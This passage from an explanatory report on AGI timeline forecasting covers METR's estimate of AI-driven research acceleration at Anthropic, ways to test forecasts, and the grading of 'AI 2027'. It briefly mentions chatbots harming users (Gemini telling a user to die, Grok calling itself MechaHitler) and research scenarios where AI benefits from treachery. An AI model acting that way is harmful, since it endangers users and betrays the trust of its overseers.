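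Real companies don't have a fixed number of chips. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI progress can therefore stay very fast even if the feedback is weak.

#### Evidence on each quantity

A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible illustrates diminishing returns. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that a further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that time goes into ideas that fail. METR then had six AI models continue from the 78th record, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and they contributed only small improvements.

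Early gains from AI may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches may clear them quickly, but after that the harvest depends on people again. If agents can still find only the easy improvements, a company will see a burst of progress that partly fades until the next model can find harder ones.

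There is much less evidence on how far labour can replace compute, because no company has published an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed. Besides a shortage of compute for experiments, Cunningham and his co-author say that shortages of data, training compute or computing power to run AI workers could end an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

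#### Is it happening at Anthropic?

Anthropic has the most evidence of acceleration of any company. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research each model can lead under human supervision. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. When it published the index, it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

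Those two findings are compatible. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with the rest of the work, but the share that AI leads can grow a lot before the pace doubles.

METR found a larger acceleration in the investigation that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward in November. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October and interviewed its staff. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A slightly earlier Anthropic report gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included several unreleased models.

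Infobae lists reasons why the estimated 1.9-fold acceleration could be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than in those years, for example, the acceleration would shrink to about 1.5 times. The estimate would be too low if automating more research tasks sped up progress further.

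METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Both explanations could be partly right, because spending also buys staff, data and compute for experiments. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals, which it can't repeat now that it leads.

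Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, which makes this disagreement hard to resolve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

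OpenAI's data seem to conflict with the Anthropic result, because they show AI's success on real research tasks rising slowly from June to October. The companies may differ, but Cunningham and colleagues also describe how both trends could occur at once. AI might get rapidly better at the measurable parts of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. Anthropic's index would then rise quickly, while the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues tested would improve slowly. In that case the acceleration would matter less for forecasts of TED-AI than for forecasts of the Automated Coder.

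Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, concluded from the public evidence that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR's findings are a good reason to think AI now has a larger effect than he found, but a much weaker reason to expect each further gain to arrive sooner than the last, as the shortest takeoff forecasts require.

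In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it had previously made in about two years. If this acceleration is self-sustaining, the same amount of progress should next take well under a year, and then even less, without faster growth in compute or staff. If it takes another year, AI has raised the pace once and the feedback is weak. A company could find out sooner by randomly assigning different amounts of AI labour and compute to similar research projects. If projects with ten times the AI labour but the same compute achieved little more than the others, Erdil would be right that chips limit progress.

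## What can be tested before the event

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and older predictions give little reason for trust. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions about AI timelines. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. These results don't show that today's forecasts are wrong, since most older predictions were informal and had vague targets, but they are a reason not to trust an expert's date on reputation alone.

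Forecasters can test parts of a forecast before the event, and each test can catch some kinds of mistake. They can check the forecast's predictions about events due sooner, measure the model's inputs, run the model on past data, vary its assumptions, ask outsiders to rebuild it, or compare it with other methods.

### Predictions that come due early

A correct prediction is evidence for a view only if other views made the same event less likely. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that AGI is a few years away (the early view) or decades away (the late view). After a prediction comes true, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

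new odds = old odds × (chance of the event on the early view ÷ chance on the late view)

The chances in this table are invented.

| Chance on the early view | Chance on the late view | Confidence in the early view if it happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The odds barely rise in the top row, from 1 to 1.2, but in the bottom row they rise from 1 to 10, even though the event had only an even chance on the early view. A forecaster who wants to be tested should therefore look for events that rivals think unlikely, even if that means being wrong half the time.

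Thirteen independent successes like the one in the top row would give about as much evidence as one like the bottom row. But test scores aren't independent, because a single better model tends to raise most of them.

Test scores can't settle Lifland and Erdil's disagreement about when AGI will arrive. According to Epoch AI's analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, a crucial difference between them is what they think the scores mean. Erdil can expect scores to rise about as fast as Lifland does and still put AGI decades away, because he doubts that high scores bring AI much closer to doing most jobs. If scores rise as both expect, neither has much reason to change his AGI forecast.

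In that survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on questions about 2025. This is weak evidence about Erdil's position. The website AI Digest recruited the 421 participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and 90% of them expected such machines by 2040, so most of the disagreement was over years rather than decades.

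Some people have cited Greenblatt's second place and Cotra's third as a reason to listen to them. In a discussion of the essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland, who helps run the survey, wrote that people may be reading too much into so few questions. Only ten had usable answers. Still, a forecaster named in advance would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing in the top three by luck, so the high places of two already familiar forecasters probably reflect some skill. The results don't show whether skill at predicting one year of progress extends to predicting AGI. The organisers could learn a little about this by asking the same people questions that take three or five years to settle and seeing whether the leaders stay ahead.

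#### Testing a whole scenario

A scenario such as *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and its authors knew that some were unlikely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For example, they forced themselves to choose specific goals for the AI, though he recalls giving that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

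Choosing the most likely event at every step would instead have made the story too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any month is an ordinary one, but the chance of at least one extraordinary event in two years is 52%. Lifland thinks the story probably had too few such events. A count of right and wrong details therefore means little unless readers know how many details the authors expected to get right.

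The scenario's most distinctive predictions also come late. Until the end of 2026, AI mainly gets better at coding and begins to speed up AI research, which someone who expects superintelligence later could also have predicted. In 2027, China steals the leading company's AI, and AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Those events would favor the early forecast over later ones, but by then there would be little time to act on that evidence.

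Even if the whole story came true, it would be weak evidence for the timelines model published with it. Lifland told AXRP that the model mainly explained the authors' reasoning. They did the modelling fairly late, when moving the story's events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The story's date was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began, so a success would be evidence of his good judgement more than of sound equations.

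Colleagues can struggle to find a useful test too. After the August 2026 update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AGI were no closer together than before, although Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away. The reader asked which milestones would settle the difference. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning but didn't name a milestone.

### Testing the model itself

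Some inputs describe the present, so researchers can measure them. In a note for METR, Kwa suggests several ways to do this for his eight-parameter model, in which uplift equals 1 ÷ (1 − f) and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. An uplift of 2x means AI can do half the work. Researchers could estimate uplift from randomised trials or staff surveys, or have judges rate the success and difficulty of real jobs that people gave to coding agents. To find how fast the share is growing, they could repeat the studies, or give older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones.

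Good measurements of uplift a year apart would be very valuable. In Kwa's model, uplift minus one grows by the same factor each year as long as effective compute grows steadily, and it reaches 99 when AI can do 99% of the work. As a hypothetical example, suppose one study finds an uplift of 1.5x today and another finds 3x a year later. Uplift minus one would have grown fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, and at that rate would reach 99 in less than three more years. If the second study finds only 2x, reaching 99 would take over six and a half more years.

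These dates still depend on the automation curve keeping its shape, and measurements of present-day AI cannot establish that it will. Similarly, Epoch's later measurements corrected Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress but did not show whether brains were a good guide to how much compute AGI needs.

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions one at a time to see how far the predicted date moves. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure first, as Kwa did when he found that the speed of automation matters much more than labour's share of the returns. But it tests only the assumptions in the model, so a model with no term for a missing breakthrough will appear insensitive to one.

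#### Why the past is a poor test

A backtest runs a model on past data to see whether it would have predicted what followed. It works well for weather models because there are thousands of past days to test them on. As Kwa notes, AI did too little AI research before 2025 for anyone to test his model this way.

With his inputs at the middle of their ranges, letting AI do a share f of the work multiplies the speed of research by about [1 ÷ (1 − f)]^0.21. If AI could do 5% (an invented figure) of the work in 2023, research would have gone about 1% faster. Epoch's estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms at the time ranged from 1.6x to 4.5x, so nobody could have detected a 1% change. A model that included this feedback would have matched the past as well as one that left it out.

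At 40% automation, the gain is only about 11%. At 90%, it is about 60%, which researchers might be able to see. But by then, a forecast meant to give governments early warning would have lost most of its use.

Running a model backwards can still reveal a flaw by producing an absurd result, as it did when titotal tried it with the April 2025 model. Backtests of these models can't yet confirm that a sensible result is correct.

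#### Outside checks

Outsiders can rerun a model's code, rewrite it from its description, or build a model with a different structure. Checking the code is easiest and has already exposed errors in the April 2025 model. Rerunning the code won't reveal that a correctly coded assumption is false. A different model can help with that, but only if it drops the assumption, and Kwa's version kept several assumptions from the AI Futures Model.

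Sarma and colleagues want these checks to become routine. They propose independent replication of the influential models, rival models built on different structural assumptions, and "red teams" to look for circumstances in which a forecast fails. A shared record of every model's assumptions would help researchers see which differences in assumptions produce different dates. For short-run accuracy, they recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

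Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting unfavourably with climate modelling, where large research communities have tested one another's work for decades. They want validation teams in universities, government and civil society, independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast. That independence will be hard to achieve in such a small field. For example, Sarma and colleagues thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on their review.

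They also concede that on the shortest timelines most of this work would come too late, but they still recommend it because building it unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than needing it and not having it. Since time may be short, funders should probably start with rewards for finding errors and with small rival models. Kwa's model took hours to build, while a new research institution would take years.

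### When several methods agree

In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that the group's three methods for predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive had "independently" produced basically the same answer. He had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the group then calculated the results.

The agreement deserves more confidence if the methods' errors are independent. Suppose each method is typically off by 24 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates is typically off by about 14 months. But if the methods share an error of typically 22 months and each has a separate error of typically 10 months, the average is still off by about 23 months. The three dates would also be closer together in this case, so close agreement can be a sign of a shared mistake.

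The three methods share projections, research equations and the people who chose the parameters, and those people influenced one another. In the simple uplift calculation, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, which moved his date about six months later.

The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland's uplift forecast is a weaker check than Kokotajlo's because Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

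Kokotajlo mentions a further convergence. If progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This comparison uses observations since April 2025, but it stretches a schedule that he and his colleagues wrote, so it partly compares his views with his earlier ones. It also assumes that a pace measured before AI automates coding will hold afterwards.

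Kwa's model is a better check because somebody else built it, but it overlaps with the uplift method in a less obvious way. When effective compute grows steadily, his automation curve makes uplift minus one grow exponentially, and the simple uplift calculation assumes the same growth. If uplift stalls because the last tasks are unusually hard, both will give dates that are too early.

Sarma and colleagues think the evidence is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same error. The comparison would be a stronger test if separate teams set the parameters for each method and recorded them before anyone calculated a date.

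### Scoring a forecast when companies slow down

In its newer forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. This is reasonable, since a model of AI research is little help in predicting politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score.

Forecasting platforms usually cancel a conditional question if its condition isn't met. Under that rule, these forecasts might never receive a score, because some law or company decision will always keep progress below the fastest feasible pace. For example, several companies paused some of their training in 2026.

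The alternative is to estimate how long the slowdowns delayed AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and it arrives in June 2029. If pauses delayed it by two months, it would otherwise have arrived in April 2029, still after the deadline. If they delayed it by eight months, it would have arrived in October 2028, before the deadline. A forecaster who estimates the delay afterwards will almost inevitably be tempted to choose the larger figure.

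Forecasters could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as a slowdown and who will estimate its length. They could also publish a numerical unconditional forecast alongside the conditional one, so that anyone can score it.

Forecasters can also predict how capabilities relate to one another instead of when they arrive. In August, the AI Futures Project put the best AI model at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and growth at 15 points a year. Kokotajlo's central estimates put uplift at 2x, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months, or about every 6 points. These estimates imply an uplift of about 5x when the index reaches 174. If companies pause for a year, that prediction can still be tested, but later. It would test the part of the forecasting model that turns general capability into automated work, but not the speed of progress.

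#### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a shared target, and Moore himself later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract money and researchers, making those forecasts more likely to come true.

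Forecasts could also alarm governments into slowing AI down. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* was written as a story partly because that makes the subject feel more pressing to a wide audience. If officials responded by delaying AI by five years, the scenario would score badly as a prediction because it had worked as a warning. Nobody has estimated how large either effect is, so a forecaster whose predicted date passes can't rule out that the forecast changed the event's timing.

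### Whether the work is worth funding

These difficulties make it hard to show donors what they are paying for. In 2026, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and its donors fund much of this field. The essay was written by a successful forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold and had made tens of thousands of dollars betting on another site.

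The essay estimates that donors in the movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, though the author hadn't added up the grants. For that much money, the author expects results as visible as those of other causes, such as hens out of cages or the roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. The essay argues that supporters began with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to solve with it, and that the movement keeps funding the tool because forecasting is fun and part of its culture. If forecasts improved decisions, the essay argues, more of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions and less to building platforms.

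The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive declared his interest and replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He thought the institute should be compared with think tanks and data providers, whose benefits are also hard to trace, rather than with charities that can count the people they help.

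His best public example comes from the institute's 2022 tournament. Participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, but progress on those tests didn't explain their disagreements about AI's impact. The forecasts helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better tests because they showed that the available evidence couldn't settle the argument.

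He also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had disappointed him on AI capabilities, since they often underestimated progress, and that the institute still needed to identify the people worth trusting. When one commenter objected that influencing a policy isn't the same as improving it, he agreed and said the institute gives its funders the confidential details so that they can judge.

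The essay's strongest point is about the burden of proof. A donor who can't see the confidential cases has only the institute's word that its advice was used, and no evidence that it helped. But some of the essay's examples of success set an unfair standard for research. Influential forecasts such as Cotra's can affect where money goes whether or not anyone tests them, and donors who stopped paying for forecasts would still have to act on some view of AGI. These are better reasons to fund checks on the influential forecasts than to fund another platform.

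Lifland partly agreed with the essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Discussing it on the forum LessWrong, he said that pooling many quick forecasts hadn't worked very well so far, though he expected the method to become more useful as AGI gets closer. He had spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition of the yearly survey and called the decision to run it borderline. He was more excited about long, careful work such as *AI 2027*, which he values mainly for new ways of thinking about the problem rather than for particular numbers. If he is right, donors will need some way other than the accuracy of its predictions to judge whether such work was worth the money.

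The essay's author replied that *AI 2027* would turn out wrong even if its events had twice as long to happen, and would make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. The author offered to bet that a "robot economy" will cover less than 20% of the world's oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland thought the author would probably win, but put the chance of robots covering 20% or more at about one in three. Someone who starts out equally confident in Lifland's estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 1% should become 97% confident in Lifland's if the robots reach that scale by then, but should drop only from 50% to 40% if they don't.

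## How the dated predictions have turned out

Enough dates have now passed to score several of these forecasts. In most cases the forecasters have done the scoring themselves.

### An essay from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay tells a story about each year up to 2026. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

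He expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with companies spending over $100 million to train a model and earning it back the same year. By the end of that year, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year. For 2025, he expected companies to focus less on making models bigger than on letting them work longer before answering, in groups he called bureaucracies, which closely resemble today's teams of AI agents. He also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, and then to argue about the confusing results, which happened a lot in 2025.

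He was most wrong about politics, where he expected a flood of AI propaganda from 2024 onwards and, by 2026, separate technology for liberals and conservatives. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse and the new factories were late. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research instead.

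Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that both happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

These predictions are hard to score, and some are so loose that a sympathetic grader could count almost any miss as correct. The Diplomacy AI played as well as people only when they didn't know it was an AI, so a strict grader might not count it. Kokotajlo says his predictions about chip factories included too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong they were. He calls his propaganda prediction a miss, but he also thinks the effect might be as large as he predicted, because the people who run bot farms don't publish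 their data. One reader of the interview thought he had been right about propaganda, since chatbots that flatter their users shape opinion without any visible party line.

Another reason for caution is that people remember the forecasts that came true, even if only by luck. If a thousand people had written such essays, one would have looked prophetic by chance. Hardly anyone else wrote one, so luck probably explains less of this record than it would if many people had. Kokotajlo does say he was lucky to get some of the exact years right.

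When Collier asked him how much this record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thinks *AI 2027* should be harder to get right because it covers more technological change in less time. The 2021 essay followed AI from predicting text to working as an agent, while *AI 2027* includes new designs, AI that learns on the job and an intelligence explosion.

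### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has more numbers in it, and the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the results as a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A pace of 1x is on schedule, and 0.5x is half as fast.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python code, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace. For a milestone that arrived late, the pace can be calculated by dividing the time the scenario allowed by the time it took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and in the scenario the leading company is worth $500 billion two months later.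 OpenAI took six months to reach that value, which is about 0.33 times the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | About 0.19x |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1x |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.33x |
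| 80% time horizon, against the model's typical path | – | – | 1.04x |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | – | – | 0.66x |

(The paces for SWE-bench and for company value come from the simple divisions above, and the authors' spreadsheet may treat them differently.)

The two paces for time horizon differ because the graph that the group published with the scenario had a coding error. The higher figure compares METR's measurements with a typical simulation in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so it is the better test of the model. But readers in April 2025 had only the graph, so the lower figure, 0.66x, is the fairer grade for the group's public forecast.

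Overall, progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

The difference comes from compute, which accounted for 7 of the 15 single predictions, most of them on pace. If all seven were at 1x and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 0.5x, the single predictions would average 0.73x but the categories would average 0.6x. The authors sensibly prefer to average by category, which gave them the lower grade, because they are mostly unsure how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and less unsure how much compute companies will have.

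They also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on pace. They had predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but struggle to get many people to use them, and that coding agents would begin to change programming. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) supports this. Browsers with built-in agents from Perplexity and OpenAI struggled to find users, and a trial of selling Walmart goods inside ChatGPT gave poor results.

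The authors admit to some misses. They predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the real gap looked more like zero to two months. They also predicted that chatbots would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Then xAI's Grok started calling itself MechaHitler. The authors call this only a potential counterexample, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had prompted and Grok's was partly prompted. They also note that their correct prediction about how companies write down rules for their models was already true when they made it.

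#### The August revision

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise may come from changes in what it graded. The group dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about compute, which had mostly done well. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when the aim is to measure the current pace, but the February and August figures cover different sets of predictions, so comparing them can't show how much progress sped up.

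The authors considered the early-2026 part of the story, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 part was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority. The authors aren't experts on China, but they think they would have heard if this had happened. They thought the story was still about right on how far Chinese models trail the best American ones (about seven months, compared with six in the story), and that 12% was still a reasonable guess for China's share of the world's AI compute.

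Their largest numerical error was about public attention. A survey measure they had chosen in advance showed no increase, although they felt that people were talking about AI much more than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, and perhaps they should have, but forecasters choose measures beforehand so that later impressions can't change the grade. Public attention is also a poor indicator of how fast AI is improving, so it arguably doesn't belong in an estimate of pace.

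### Turning a pace into a date

Kokotajlo used the August grading to predict when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. The method stretches the scenario's calendar:

months from publication to the AC = months the scenario allowed ÷ pace

The group published the scenario at the start of April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, full automation would take 21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 21 ÷ 0.6 = 35 months and arrive in March 2028. These dates match the group's own dates of mid-2027 and early 2028.

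| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58x | Lowest average by category, February | April 2028 |
| 0.6x | Kokotajlo's slower case, August | March 2028 |
| 0.75x | Kokotajlo's main case, August | August 2027 |
| 0.84x | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 |
| 0.9x | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

Averaging the same February grades in two different ways therefore gives dates up to 11 months apart. The date also depends on when the scenario's AC arrives. If it arrives in March 2027, the month shown on the published graph, the 75% date moves to late October 2027 and the 60% date to June 2028.

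In February the authors also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff. At a pace of 65%, this moved the start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028 and its end from mid-2029 to mid-2030. Not all of them treat the stretched calendar as their forecast. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's August median for the AC as November 2027, three months after his 75% date, and Lifland's as January 2030, well over two years after that date.

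### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

*AI 2027* gives figures for the end of 2026, and in February its authors listed some of them so that readers could check them. In its story, the leading company by then earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. In a typical simulation that matches the story's speed, AI can also complete tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success.

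Revenue has already passed the target. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the scenario's $38 billion for September 2026 with the roughly $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at that time. Company value was further from its target. OpenAI's value would have to grow fivefold in about 14 months, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026.

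The research speed-up may also be ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which would put reality five months ahead of the story. The 1.7x figure for November covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from using more chips, while the story's 1.9x for December covers only software research. If software normally supplies half of all progress, a software speed-up of 1.9x raises the overall pace to only 1.45x, and an overall pace of 1.7x requires a software speed-up of 2.4x.

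This result depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution to the overall pace is about 1.2x. By the same arithmetic, software research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and the story would have predicted a larger speedup than has happened. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

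Time horizons are well behind the story's prediction. By METR's original ratio, 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so the story's three weeks at 80% success would mean 12 to 18 weeks at 50%. In November, the best models could finish tasks of about one week. Closing that gap would take about four more doublings, or 13 to 15 months at the recent rate of 3.6 months each. The February grade of 1.04x did not show this gap because the model's predicted path was still fairly flat in 2025 and climbs steeply through 2026.

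The gap is even larger on real work. Naam calculated an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's own research tasks, and three working weeks is 450 times that. Even if OpenAI's experts are 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's testers, the gap is still a factor of 25 to 90.

If METR's central estimate is right, AI sped up research considerably before it could reliably do weeks of work alone, whereas in the story the two happen together. That would support the group's decision in August to rely less on time horizons. But the mismatch is also a reason to doubt the 1.7x, since researchers can measure time horizons more directly than AI's contribution to a company's progress.

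#### A newer model's worse surprise

The AI Futures Model did worse here than the older story. Less than three months before the November update, each author had run it with their own settings. Even with Kokotajlo's, which gave the fastest progress, it put the chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November at under 4%. The authors treat this as a failure, although a single unlikely event can't refute a model. They looked for the cause in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

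Other specialists were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and he argues in his later post that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same thing.

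### When authors grade themselves

*AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, who chose which predictions to grade, estimated the values that nobody publishes and decided how to average the results. They have been fairly open about this, putting every estimate in a public spreadsheet, preferring the average that gave them a lower score and reporting the time-horizon result that counted against them. But even honest graders have to make many small choices, and they know which answer would help them.

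Research uplift is the best example. The critical blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. It also argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The authors said the uplift figure was low because, when they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the story, so AI seemed to have made almost no progress on this measure even though it had improved.

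By November, the same authors estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the story. It had gone from their worst result to one of their best in nine months. AI improved a great deal in that time, but the change also shows how uncertain the estimates are. If the overall grade averages five categories equally, moving one from 0.17x to 1x raises the grade by 17 percentage points, which shifts the date of the AC by more than half a year.

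Most outside gradings reuse the authors' numbers, so they provide only a limited independent check. Observer repeats the February result as roughly two-thirds. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, citing the August figure of 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts disputes what the 65% means, but its 17% figure also comes from the authors.

The post *Checking in on AI-2027* is a more independent assessment, written by an outsider. Its author found that essentially all of the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, a pace of about 0.83x. This is a more favorable result than the scenario authors' own assessment, but it covers only the earliest predictions, which the post's author concedes were the easiest to verify.

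Outsiders can also grade the wrong forecast. Second Thoughts quoted one author as saying that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. An author replied that *AI 2027* hardly mentions propaganda before mid-2026, and that the failed prediction came from the 2021 essay. The author added that AI companies' revenue had risen above the scenario's figure since the February grading.

It would be better if someone outside the group set the list of predictions, the data source for each and the averaging method before the next results come in. The spreadsheet would make this easy. The list would then stay the same between gradings, though this wouldn't help with research uplift until someone measures it properly.

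### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest's survey had fewer of these problems because its questions were fixed in advance and most of the answers were public numbers. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table gives the median forecasts, most of them from around the start of 2025, and the outcomes at the end of the year.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
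|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in code) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
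| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores soon after the survey opened, including SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%.)

The forecasts for test scores were good. Two were almost exact, and only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench often hadn't extended the existing trend, or they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

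The forecasters' large error was on revenue. They guessed about half the true figure, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone else. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, because its number for OpenAI was from August 2024, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the roughly $6.4 billion that the three companies were earning by the end of 2024 gives only $19.2 billion.

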